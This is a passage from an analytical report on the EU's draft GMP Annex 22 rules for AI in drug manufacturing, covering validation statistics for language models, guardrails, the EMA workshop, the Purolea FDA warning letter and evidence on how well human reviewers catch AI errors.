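An exclusion also blocks uses that would add a safeguard, such as having the model challenge a specialist's grade. If the specialist works as carefully as before, the model can catch some mistakes without removing any existing protection. Under the current wording, the factory would probably have to switch it off. Alstrup said that a regulator's job was to "create guardrails for the highway, not pick the vehicle", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on language models.

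### Relying on reviewers or guardrails

PIC/S already relies on human review for generative AI in non-critical work, and in critical work it accepts such review as a reason to test a permitted model less. Extending this reliance on review to language models in critical work would be a small change to the text. Alstrup doubted that human review would work at scale, because people have too much output to read and become less vigilant when a model is usually right.

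Guardrails aren't subject to fatigue as human reviewers are, but they need something to check against. If the assistant's draft report gives the dryer's temperature as 60 °C and the record gives 70 °C, ordinary software can catch the mismatch. It can also reject a batch number that doesn't exist. But it cannot detect that a severity of "low" is wrong for a particular deviation, because "low" is a permitted value and choosing the right severity takes the judgement the factory wanted help with. The factory could use a second language model to check the severity, but that model would have many of the weaknesses the guardrail was meant to control.

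Guardrails suit tasks such as copying facts from a record far better than grading, and much of the case for them depends on the task.

Guardrails and reviewers together catch fewer errors than they would if they missed errors independently. The errors most likely to pass a guardrail are well-formed and plausible, and a tired reviewer will miss those too. If each misses 10% of errors, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but close to 10% do when both miss mostly the same errors.

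### Industry's case for judging by risk

In February 2026, drug-industry associations asked EMA to allow language models even in critical applications if "a robust risk-based framework" supported their use (EMA, 2026). The regulators replied that they had no position yet and would pass the comments to the drafters.

The idea had advanced somewhat by May, when Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, told Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to adjust the text. It could focus on how a model affects product quality and patient safety, and how a firm can reduce the risks, rather than on whether the model is deterministic.

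There are good reasons for this. Wrong decisions harm patients whatever kind of software contributed to them, and drug makers already use ICH Q9 to judge other risks by their consequences. A rule tied to a technology also becomes outdated quickly. Engineers solved the repeatability problem within months of the draft's publication, and Alstrup said the group was following improvements in reliability.

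The proposal's weakness is that the firm rates its own risk, so "risk-based" could come to mean that anything is allowed with enough paperwork. Industry's request depends on what "robust" means, and the associations would need to show what evidence would make a firm stop using a generative model.

### The workshop of June and July 2026

EMA took these questions to an expert workshop. It broadcast the open session on the first day, 30 June, and the drafting group met in private on 1 July to review what the experts had said. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) divides the questions into six topics, each with a leader from an industry association. The leaders came from the Parenteral Drug Association (PDA), ISPE and EFPIA, which represents research-based drug companies in Europe.

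| Topic | Led by | One of the harder questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models | EFPIA | How should a firm manage risk where faults are hard to detect and could seriously affect patients? |
| Technical reliability and incident response | PDA | How reliably can guardrails prevent, detect or contain hallucinations and fabricated data? |
| Human oversight and accountability | EFPIA | How much human review does a firm still need once it has guardrails? |
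| Validation and lifecycle management | ISPE | What evidence would show that a guardrail is reliable enough? |
| Strategic risk and compliance limits | EFPIA | Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough? |
| Cybersecurity and outsourced activities | PDA | What happens when somebody else controls the guardrails? |

EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but representatives of companies that mostly want the exclusion relaxed led every discussion, including the one on where to draw the limits. They know the factories best, but they are not the obvious people to argue for keeping generative models out of a decision. EMA did ask them to report both agreement and disagreement among the experts, and it expects the workshop to produce a report.

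Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators may relax the exclusion, since they would be unlikely to spend two days on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to reconsider. That is a reasonable guess, but some of the questions suggest that the exclusion could stay. EMA asked whether the guardrails needed for some functions might take so much effort that firms should not use generative AI there at all.

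### Decisions that might stay closed

The strongest candidates are decisions where a mistake is hard to notice, impossible to reverse and too rare to measure. To be 95% confident that its model under-grades fewer than one serious deviation in 1,000, a factory would need to test it on about 3,000 serious deviations and find all of them graded correctly. A factory that has 20 a year would need 150 years to collect them. It could borrow cases from other sites, but Bhandari's client learned that one site's deviations can be very unlike another's. A tablet camera is much easier to test, because the factory can make 3,000 chipped tablets in a morning.

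Lack of proof can't be the whole argument, since nobody has shown that the specialists meet this standard either. The argument is stronger when no later step would reveal the mistake. Someone reviewing the batch record might still catch a wrong severity grade, but a recall comes too late for patients who have already taken a bad batch. In the EU, a named Qualified Person must certify each batch before release, so the law already reserves that decision for a human. The drafters could still settle whether a model may advise that person.

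A short list of decisions closed to AI is compatible with judging by risk. The list would apply to a static classifier as much as to a language model, because the reason for closing a decision such as product release is the consequences of a mistake. Those consequences seem a sounder basis for a prohibition than whether the software gives the same answer twice. But the drafters would have to choose the decisions, and every company would have a reason to want its own use left off the list.

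### The comments and the timetable

McGhee's summary gives 5,600 comments on the draft of Annex 22, but EMA put the number at about 1,300 two months after Alstrup's talk. The larger figure probably covers all three drafts that the European Commission (2025) published together: Annex 22, Annex 11 and Chapter 4, on documentation. Annex 11 drew about 2,900 comments, which would leave a plausible 1,400 or so for Chapter 4. EMA's figure is the better one for Annex 22 alone.

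In February, EMA expected Annex 22 to be published by the end of 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of giving the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission then has to publish it. That fits with EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, which give the latest official estimate for publication as early 2027. This date could slip again because the inspectors plan to finish Annex 22 in parallel with Annex 11, which it supplements, and the many comments on Annex 11 could delay both.

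The draft annex that companies commented on in 2025 excluded generative models from critical manufacturing. If the drafters replace that exclusion with conditions for using guardrails, most companies may not see the conditions until the final annex is published, unless the Commission consults again.

### The American contrast

The FDA's software assurance guidance for device makers covers AI tools without exception. For example, an insulin pump manufacturer may use a language model in a function with high process risk if it can produce enough evidence that the model is fit for that use. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance for medicines doesn't exclude any type of model either.

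This leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement, and the FDA may discover a poor decision only after the fact. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the agency included a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI in a warning letter to a drug manufacturer. The firm had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA cited the regulation that makes the quality unit responsible for approving such documents, and did not object to the use of AI itself.

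American drug makers can't ignore the European debate, because those that export to the EU have to meet EU GMP wherever their factories are.

Until the annex is final, the tablet factory could lawfully try to justify a language model for severity grading under the current Annex 11, but this would be a commercial risk because it might have to withdraw the tool within months. A safer plan is to use the language model to draft reports and to train a small, frozen classifier on the factory's own graded deviations to propose severities. The classifier may handle an operator's unusual phrasing less well, but it could stay in use if the final annex keeps the exclusion. If the final annex drops the exclusion, the factory can test both on the same deviations and decide which one its specialists should use.

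## Testing a model whose answers vary

To choose between the classifier and the language model, the tablet factory needs a test that is fair to both. The draft Annex 22 describes such a test in more detail than any other regulatory text. PIC/S wrote that part of the draft for static, deterministic models, but most of it also works for a language model with some changes.

### Metrics for grades and for free text

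For a model that sorts items into classes, PIC/S suggests starting with a confusion matrix, which counts how often each combination of correct answer and model answer occurs. Suppose the factory tests its severity classifier on 1,000 deviations and treats low and medium risk as one class.

| Correct grade | Model grades "high" | Model grades lower |
|---|---|---|
| High (60 deviations) | 57 | 3 |
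| Lower (940 deviations) | 94 | 846 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of high-risk deviations that the model finds (57/60, or 95%). Specificity is the share of the others that it correctly grades lower (846/940, or 90%). Precision is the share of the model's "high" grades that are right (57/151, or 38%). The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × P × R / (P + R), which gives 0.54 here. Accuracy, the share of all grades that are right, is 90%. A program that graded nothing "high" would reach 94%, so accuracy is a poor measure when serious cases are rare.

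A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as the events it looks for become rarer. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a review, describes a detector of side effects with about 95% sensitivity and 94% specificity, yet only about 15% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about 1.1% of the hospital encounters involved a real event. Among 10,000 encounters, the detector would find about 105 of roughly 110 real events and raise about 590 false alarms.

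A draft deviation report has no single correct version to compare it with, but the factory can write a grading rule that passes or fails each draft. A draft might fail if it changes a number, adds a fact that is not in the record, leaves out the containment step or states a cause that nobody has established. Ordinary error rates then apply. In comments on the draft annex, ISPE (2025) argued that recall and F1 do not apply to generated text, and suggested measures such as relevance and coherence. The factory would do better to use the grading rule, because a report can be coherent and still give the dryer's temperature as 60 °C instead of 70 °C.

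The rule should count drafts rather than individual facts. If a draft contains 30 facts and the model gets each one right 99.5% of the time, about 14% of drafts will contain at least one error (1 − 0.995³⁰).

### Published results on quality and drug-safety tasks

Few peer-reviewed validation studies of language models exist in pharmaceutical quality management, as the review *Large language models in healthcare quality management* notes. The closest evidence comes from clinical trials, device complaints and drug safety.

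*Using Large Language Models for Advanced and Flexible Labelling of Protocol Deviations* (Zou, Popko and Gaudio, 2025) describes a test at the drug company Roche. A model was asked to pick out departures from a trial's plan that might affect how doctors judged the progress of a cancer. Two senior quality leads had labelled the 309 test cases. The team tried three versions of the instructions, each with nine combinations of sampling settings. Recall, the share of relevant deviations the model found, ranged from 28% to 85%, and nearly all of the difference came from the instructions. The best version found at least 82% at every setting, while the worst never found more than 34%. At the highest recall, the model flagged about 178 of the 309 deviations, and about half of those flags were wrong. Roche accepted this because it wanted experts to see as many relevant cases as possible, but it leaves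 them a lot to read.

Coding complaints is harder because there are more possible answers. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) uses reports of medical-device problems that the FDA publishes with codes for what happened to the device and the patient. There were 1,154 codes, and a typical report carried about nine. GPT-5, given ten similar reports as examples, and a small Llama model trained for the task tied for the best average F1 score across codes, at 0.54. The small model did better on the most common codes (0.74 against 0.68) and much worse on the rarest (0.12 against 0.34). This is a concern for a factory that plans to use a small classifier for severity, because its most serious deviations may also be its rarest.

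Staff who take in reports of drug side effects check that they are complete, look for duplicates and set priorities, according to *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on a narrower judgement, naming the drug most likely to have caused the reaction. Across several models and prompting styles, the answers matched an expert panel's in 87% to 92% of the 45 cases that could be scored. Pharmacy students' answers matched in 87%, and the suspects named in the original reports matched in 78%. The panel had named two or more acceptable suspects in 28 of the 45 cases, which made a match easier.

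| Study | Task | Test cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Find trial deviations relevant to disease progression | 309 | 28% to 85% recall, depending mainly on the instructions |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Code device problem reports | 10,288 | Best average F1 of 0.54 |
| Jung and colleagues | Name the drug most likely to blame | 45 | 87% to 92% agreement with experts |

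These studies all used models that are now old. Roche used Llama 2, from 2023. Current models would probably score higher, but nobody can tell from these numbers how well they would grade a deviation in a drying room.

### A pass mark from the current process

PIC/S wants a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. An expert in that process defines the criteria, and the firm approves them before acceptance testing starts. A firm that wants a model to grade deviations therefore has to know how well its specialists grade them today. Drapeau believes most organisations have never measured this.

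Other experts have to settle the correct grades for the old records first, without seeing the specialists' original grades. If the factory used the original grades as the answer key, the specialists would score 100% by definition and no model could beat them. If the experts find, for example, that the specialists caught 92% of the high-risk deviations, the classifier has to find at least 92% of them.

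ISPE objected that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. The objection is weak for severity grades, since the model reads the same account and chooses from the same three grades. It is stronger for the search through ten years of past events, which no investigator ever did by hand. To test that search, the factory could hide some known recurring faults in the archive and count how many an investigator finds with and without the tool.

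### Test cases and their labels

Under the draft, test data should cover every subgroup and variation in the intended use. ISPE worried that an inspector might read "full sample space" as a demand to test every possible input, and proposed "full range" instead, covering common, rare and edge cases. For free text, only ISPE's version is feasible, because there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

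Rare subgroups need more test cases than their share of daily work would give them, which distorts the overall score. Suppose translated accounts make up 5% of deviations but half of the test, and the model misgrades 2% of ordinary accounts and 12% of translated ones. The test would show a 7% error rate, but the rate in daily use would be 2.5% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 12%). Jung and colleagues drew equal numbers of reports listing two drugs, three drugs and so on up to eleven. Two-drug reports were therefore 10% of their sample but 36% of eligible reports, so their results do not estimate performance on an ordinary week's intake. Roche's sample was also skewed, because the team deliberately included about 110 deviations with words related to "progression". A third of its test cases were relevant; if only 5% were relevant in practice, the share of flags that were correct would drop from about half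 to about 9%.

PIC/S expects a firm to justify every exclusion. Jung and colleagues left out five of their 50 cases because the dates made it impossible to judge any drug. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring agreement with experts, but a working tool will receive such records too. The factory should keep its unanswerable deviations as a separate subgroup, in which the correct answer is that the account doesn't contain enough information.

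PIC/S also advises against using AI-generated test data. A language model asked to invent a night-shift operator's account will probably write a tidier one than a real operator would.

The labels need as much care as the cases. PIC/S suggests having several experts verify them independently, but experts often disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same marking guide showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again. Jung's three experts missed their own target for agreement in a first trial round and met it only after discussing their differences. At Roche, the two leads could say only "maybe" for 60 of the 104 relevant deviations. Nobody has formally measured how consistently the FDA's coders label device reports, so labeling errors may account for part of the gap between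 0.54 and a perfect score.

Wrong labels can also make a good model look worse than it is. If three of the factory's 60 "high" labels should have been "medium", a perfect classifier would match only 57 of the 60.

### Sample size

PIC/S wants each subgroup to be large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence" but does not give a number. The simplest calculation is for a test with no failures. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The factory wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a model with an error rate of p or worse would rarely get through. Solving for n gives

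n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, n is 299. For 0.1%, it is 2,995. A handy approximation is 3/p.

Allowing one failure requires a larger sample. The factory has to add the chance of exactly one failure, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none and keep the total below 5%. For an error rate of 1%, this raises the sample from 299 to 473. The factory must also decide beforehand how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 299 cases, sees one failure and then adds another 174, a bad model gets two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing above 5%.

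A risk tier can set both the error rate and the confidence level. The values below are illustrative because no regulator has published a set.

| Function | Highest acceptable error rate | Confidence | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not high: draft reports that an investigator checks | 10% | 90% | 22 | 38 |
| High, with moderate harm if it fails | 5% | 95% | 59 | 93 |
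| High, with severe harm if it fails | 1% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| The same, with no later check | 1% | 99% | 459 | 662 |

These numbers apply to each subgroup separately. Suppose the factory tests 300 deviations, 280 from tablet production and 20 from packaging, and the model gets them all right. The overall result supports an error rate below 1% for that mix of deviations. But 20 packaging cases without a failure rule out only error rates above about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). The tool that failed at one of the sites of Bhandari's client could easily have passed a test like this. If the factory has six subgroups and wants to rule out a 5% error rate in each, it needs 59 cases from each, or 354 in total.

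### Fifty-seven out of sixty

The factory's specialists find 92% of high-risk deviations. Its classifier found 57 of 60, or 95%, but 60 cases are too few to show that the classifier is better than the specialists.

An exact 95% interval contains the true rates reasonably compatible with the result. A classifier whose true rate was at the lower limit, 86.1%, would have a 2.5% chance of finding 57 or more, and one at the upper limit, 99.0%, would have a 2.5% chance of finding 57 or fewer. The specialists' 92% is well inside that range, so the classifier could be better than they are or clearly worse.

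With 380 out of 400, also 95%, the interval would run from about 92.4% to 96.9%, which is just enough. But even if the classifier's true rate is 95%, it would miss too many cases by chance in about a third of 400-case tests. With 600 cases, the chance of passing rises to about 80%. At 20 high-risk deviations a year, however, the factory would need 30 years to collect that many.

The specialists' score is uncertain too. If it came from 46 of 50 deviations, its confidence interval runs from about 81% to 98%. Testing both on the same cases at least removes the risk that one got an easier set. Suppose the specialists had found 55 of the same 60. If exactly one deviation was missed by both, the classifier caught four that the specialists missed and missed two that they caught. If each of those six disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the classifier would do at least that well 34%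 of the time.

Instead of borrowing cases from other sites, the factory could agree in advance to accept a small shortfall. With a margin of five percentage points, the classifier would have to beat 87%. Its one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 87.6%, so 57 out of 60 would pass. But PIC/S gives this clause the heading "No decrease", which leaves little room for a margin, and five points would mean one more missed deviation a year at this factory. A better conclusion would be that the results don't justify replacing anybody with the classifier, though it may still be useful as a second opinion.

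### Repeated runs

Because a language model's answers vary, running each of the 60 cases five times gives more information about how the model behaves on those deviations. The 300 results still cover only 60 deviations, however. If the model misunderstands a word in one account, it will probably do so in all five runs.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. For n cases with k runs each, it is

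n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of runs on the same case. If the runs always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and 300 results are worth 60. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 71. Only if ρ were 0, so that the case made no difference at all, would they be worth 300.

Jung and colleagues ran each of their 45 cases five times, and their confidence intervals match those for 225 independent cases. For the simplest instructions, they reported 92% with an interval of 88% to 95%. An interval based on 45 cases would run from about 80% to 97%. The correct interval lies between these two but is closer to the wider one, because the runs mostly agreed with each other.

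Repeated runs are still worth doing, because they measure consistency. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments, each a combination of a model and a service. Each deployment received 70 requests, five times a day for two days, asking whether public documents about a blood glucose meter satisfied a requirement. In ten deployments, at least one verdict changed within the first day, and in the least consistent, 18 of the 70 did. Over both days, verdicts changed in twelve deployments. One Gemini model's verdicts stayed the same throughout the first day on both of its services, but one or two differed on the second day, so a factory should spread its runs over several days. Where none of the 70 verdicts changed, Suzuki put the upper limit for the share that might change at 4.2%, using the zero-failure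 formula with n as the 70 requests rather than the day's 350 runs. Suzuki did not measure whether the verdicts were right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency and correctness together. Its 544 questions are easy for most people and come in families of four close variants. For example, a model might have to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86%.

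If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, 16 in a row would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got wrong sometimes. A popular remedy is to run the model five times and take the most common answer. If each run is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, but voting doesn't help with questions that the model always gets wrong.

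The exam is weak evidence of the error rate on deviations. The researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. On text-only questions, the nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of families. But the factory could easily copy the design by having staff reword each test account three times, without changing the facts, and counting how often the model grades all four versions correctly.

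The validation report should give the model's average score separately from its every-time score, the share of cases it answers correctly on every attempt. The average predicts how often the model will be wrong when people ask once. Consistency matters more when people can ask again, because a supervisor in a hurry may stop at the first "low". A model that wrongly answers "low" 20% of the time has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

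### Keeping test cases out of development

PIC/S requires test data that was not used to develop or train the model. A firm can collect the test cases after training has finished or set them aside, under access control, before training starts. The firm records how often it uses them. Staff who have seen the test cases should not help to train the model. If a small firm can't avoid this, those staff may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not seen the cases.

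A language model's training data may include a test case and its answer, in which case the test measures memory. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this risk by testing on reports from July 2024 to June 2025, and they can add new reports as the FDA publishes them. The factory can avoid the problem more easily because its deviations were never on the internet. It can use deviations written after the model's release, or older ones that it has never sent to a service that trains on customers' requests.

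A second source of contamination, which the factory could easily overlook, is choosing the model's instructions using the test cases. Suppose a specialist tries ten versions of the instructions on the same 60 high-risk deviations, and the model's true success rate is 90% with each version. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best-scoring one is expected to find about 57 deviations, so the factory would report 95% for a model that finds 90%. Zou and colleagues chose the best of 27 combinations on the same 309 cases that they used to report its performance. The bias was probably small, since the nine results for the winning instructions were all within about three points of each other, but testing on new cases would have settled it. The factory should tune its instructions on one set of deviations and use a separate test set only when it has finished.

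### The test plan

Before testing, the firm approves a plan containing the intended use, metrics, acceptance criteria, a reference to the test data, the steps and the method of calculation. For a language model, the plan should also include the exact instructions, the model version, the settings, the number of runs, the rule for combining their results and the service used to access the model. Suzuki found that one Claude model cited different passages in repeated runs for 11 of 70 requests through one service, but for only one request through another.

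The plan has to specify how to handle cases where the model gives no answer. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered one model's every-time score from 67% to 63%. The plan also has to forbid rerunning a failed case until it passes. PIC/S expects the firm to investigate and justify any departure from the plan, missed criterion or unused test data.

Exploratory testing fits in before the plan, because it can reveal kinds of failure that the grading rule should cover.

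### Grading by another model

A second language model could apply the grading rule to several hundred draft reports in minutes. Kelly and colleagues used one to mark all 58,752 answers in their exam. To check its marking, they had another model review the questions on which answers had failed. This review suggested that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable. They did not report a similar audit of the answers marked right, so their check would not have shown whether the grader was too generous.

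For a factory, passing a bad draft is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. Suppose a model grades 400 drafts, rejects 20 and passes 380. Experts review all 20 rejections and a random fifth of the passes, 76 drafts, without knowing how the model graded them. They agree with 15 of the rejections and find four bad drafts among the passes. Because they reviewed one in five passes, each of those four represents five bad drafts, so the estimated total is 15 + 20 = 35, or 8.8% of all drafts, compared with the 5% the model rejected. If the experts had checked only the rejections, the factory would have lowered its estimate from 5% to 3.8% when it should have raised it.

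Even the 8.8% figure is a rough estimate, because finding four bad drafts out of 76 is compatible with about 1.5% to 13% of the passed drafts being bad. A function in a high tier would therefore need a larger audit. The experts should also grade some drafts twice, because their own disagreements limit how well any grader can match them.

### Explanations

For models in critical applications, PIC/S wants the system to record which features of each test case contributed to the result. It names two techniques, SHAP and LIME, that estimate how much each part of an input raised or lowered a prediction. Someone then checks whether those features are relevant before the firm approves the test. This can be useful for a classifier. At Bhandari's client, it might have shown that the word "sterile" was raising the risk scores.

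These techniques explain one prediction at a time, and a language model makes a new prediction for every token. A 500-token draft based on a 400-token account would produce 200,000 contributions, too many for anyone to review. Drapeau points out that asking the model for its reasons only produces more output, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Some evidence supports his doubt. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made mistakes in simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. In Suzuki's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own service, the verdict changed for 11 of 70 requests, and the passages cited as evidence changed for 23.

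The factory can learn more by changing the input. If it replaces "twenty minutes" with "two hours", the severity should not fall. If it removes the word "sterile" from an account in which sterility is irrelevant, or changes the operator's name, the severity should stay the same. The tester writes down the expected effect of each change beforehand, then counts how often the model's answers match it. Ordinary software can also check that every passage the model quotes appears in the record. Both checks show whether the model's answers depend on the right facts, though neither reveals its reasoning.

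### Confidence and undecided cases

PIC/S wants the system to log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable, and suggests that a model could answer "undecided" when the score is very low. This works if the scores match the model's accuracy, so that predictions with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

A language model can output a confidence rating when asked, but the rating may be worthless. Agarwal and colleagues ranked two models' answers by these ratings and measured how well the ranking separated good answers from bad, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings scored 0.00 and 0.01. The same models' token probabilities scored up to 0.60 and 0.54, and agreement across five runs scored 0.57 and 0.51. For models that reason at length before answering, token probabilities were a weak guide, with a median score of 0.21, and some suppliers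 don't disclose them. The team did not report how well agreement between runs works for those models.

A model's cautious wording cannot replace a score. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when their answers were right, so hedging may not indicate that an answer is wrong.

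Agreement between runs is therefore the most practical signal for a factory that buys its model, provided the factory tests that signal on its own deviations. The factory could accept a severity only when all five runs match. This would catch many unstable answers but would miss any error that the model makes every time.

The factory then has to decide how to count the undecided cases. Suppose the language model grades 45 of the 60 high-risk deviations "high", grades one "low" and returns 14 as undecided. It correctly graded 98% of the cases it decided. If the undecided ones go to specialists who catch 92% of them, the whole process finds about 96% of the high-risk deviations. If nobody reviews them, it finds 75%. The acceptance criteria should also limit how many cases the model may return, because otherwise a supplier could reach almost any score by setting the threshold so high that the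 model never grades a difficult deviation.

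## Relying on human review

If a model leaves difficult deviations undecided, the result depends on the specialists who grade them. The tablet factory also relies on its specialists to notice when the model grades a deviation wrongly. Nearly everyone who advises drug makers on AI recommends human review, but they rarely ask what share of a model's errors the reviewers catch.

### Less testing in return for a monitored reviewer

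Under PIC/S's draft Annex 22, a firm may test a model less if the model only informs a person's decision, but the firm then has to treat that person as part of the process. Clause 3.3 requires the intended use to include the reviewer's responsibility, and the firm to monitor the reviewer's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires the firm to keep records of the review. If the process is critical enough or the model lightly tested, somebody may have to review or test every output under a written procedure.

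Drug makers already know how to monitor manual work. For example, factories that fill vials test their visual inspectors with a set of vials that includes known defects. Few drug makers test the people who approve deviation grades in the same way. Bhandari considers checking the reviewer harder than validating the software, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

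Relying on human review may also save less work than it seems to. Once the model has passed its 59 test cases in a subgroup, the result stands until something changes. Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors takes about as many cases, but the factory has to repeat it because people get tired, change jobs and grow used to a tool.

### The Purolea warning letter

The warning letter Drapeau cites is the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April and addressed to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. It describes the best-documented failure to review AI output in a drug factory. FDA investigators visited for three days in October 2025, and the company told them it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. It said the agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

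The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving such documents, because the company had not checked that they were accurate and met GMP. The investigators also found that the company had sold drugs without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product to specification. The FDA requires this under 21 CFR 211.100. The company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

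AI was only one of the company's problems. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes (21 CFR 211.165(b)). It did not adequately test its ingredients, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable (21 CFR 211.84). Some of the ingredients carried a risk of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. The company's quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considered two of the products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, to be unapproved new drugs.

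The company had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA gave it 15 working days to list the discontinued products and explain how it would verify the ones still on sale. The agency also asked for notice before any restart and advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. If the company restarts and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

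NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the letter was the FDA's fourth to mention AI. A compliance consultant quoted in the article considers it the first to go into detail about AI in quality systems.

The case is poor evidence of how well human review works, because the company did so little of it. A firm that releases drugs without reviewing batch records would probably have been in trouble if people had written its documents, too. But the missing process validation would have been hard to catch even with a review. According to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, the company appears to have relied on AI both to write documents and to decide whether validation was needed. A reviewer who did not already know that validation was required could have read and signed every page the agents produced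 without finding anything wrong.

### The packaging site

At Bhandari's client, by contrast, people reviewed the tool's output but still approved every "low" and "medium" rating it gave the packaging site.

This is a consultant's account of an unnamed client, published in Pharmaceutical Online, and it gives no count of the deviations or of those that should have been rated high. It is believable because the failure could have happened with careful reviewers. Each "medium" rating, such as one for a torn carton, is plausible on its own, and the fault was visible only in the pattern across records.

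The case also shows a limit to the trade in Annex 22 between testing and human review. A reviewer can make up for some missing tests of a model, but not for a whole subgroup being left untested. PIC/S lists geographical site among the characteristics that can define a subgroup, so a firm that cuts its testing because people will check the output should still test the model for every site.

### How many errors people catch

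The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) considers it the most important measure of whether people rely on an AI tool appropriately. Williams studied the rules on AI in New York's courts, which require lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, although nobody has measured how easy the errors are to detect. Williams argues that institutions without evidence rely instead on procedures such as training, checklists and sign-offs. The same could easily happen in a quality system, where an inspector can check for a signature in seconds.

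No recent experiment measured quality staff approving deviation grades. The closest is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a study of document checking. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it, presented as an AI's answer, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

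| Type of error | Share caught | A similar error in the tablet factory |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled number, such as two digits swapped | 82% | A mistyped batch number |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A temperature from the wrong dryer |
| Number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | A severity grade that breaks the grading procedure |

The workers had seen a tutorial, and the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They still missed more than two-thirds of the errors that they could find only by applying those rules. A specialist checking a severity grade also has to apply rules. A trained specialist should do better than an online worker. However, four of the seven answers that counted towards the scores were wrong, and reviewers who see an error only once a month have less reason to be suspicious. Everyone saw the same ten tables, so each percentage is based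 on very few of them.

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

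Human review works well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians who check such notes usually know what happened in the appointment. An investigator who has visited the drying room and talked to the operator has a similar advantage when checking a draft report, but a quality manager who approves the draft from another site lacks that first-hand knowledge.

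### Attempts to raise the catch rate

Several obvious remedies have done little in experiments. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger one might have worked. Workers given three wrong answers at the start were also no better at catching later errors than those given three right ones. This suggests that showing staff a few of a model's mistakes during training won't be enough to keep them alert.

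Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more errors than enthusiasts but also rejected more correct answers. A factory could hardly hire reviewers for their scepticism, but it could avoid choosing the person who championed the tool.

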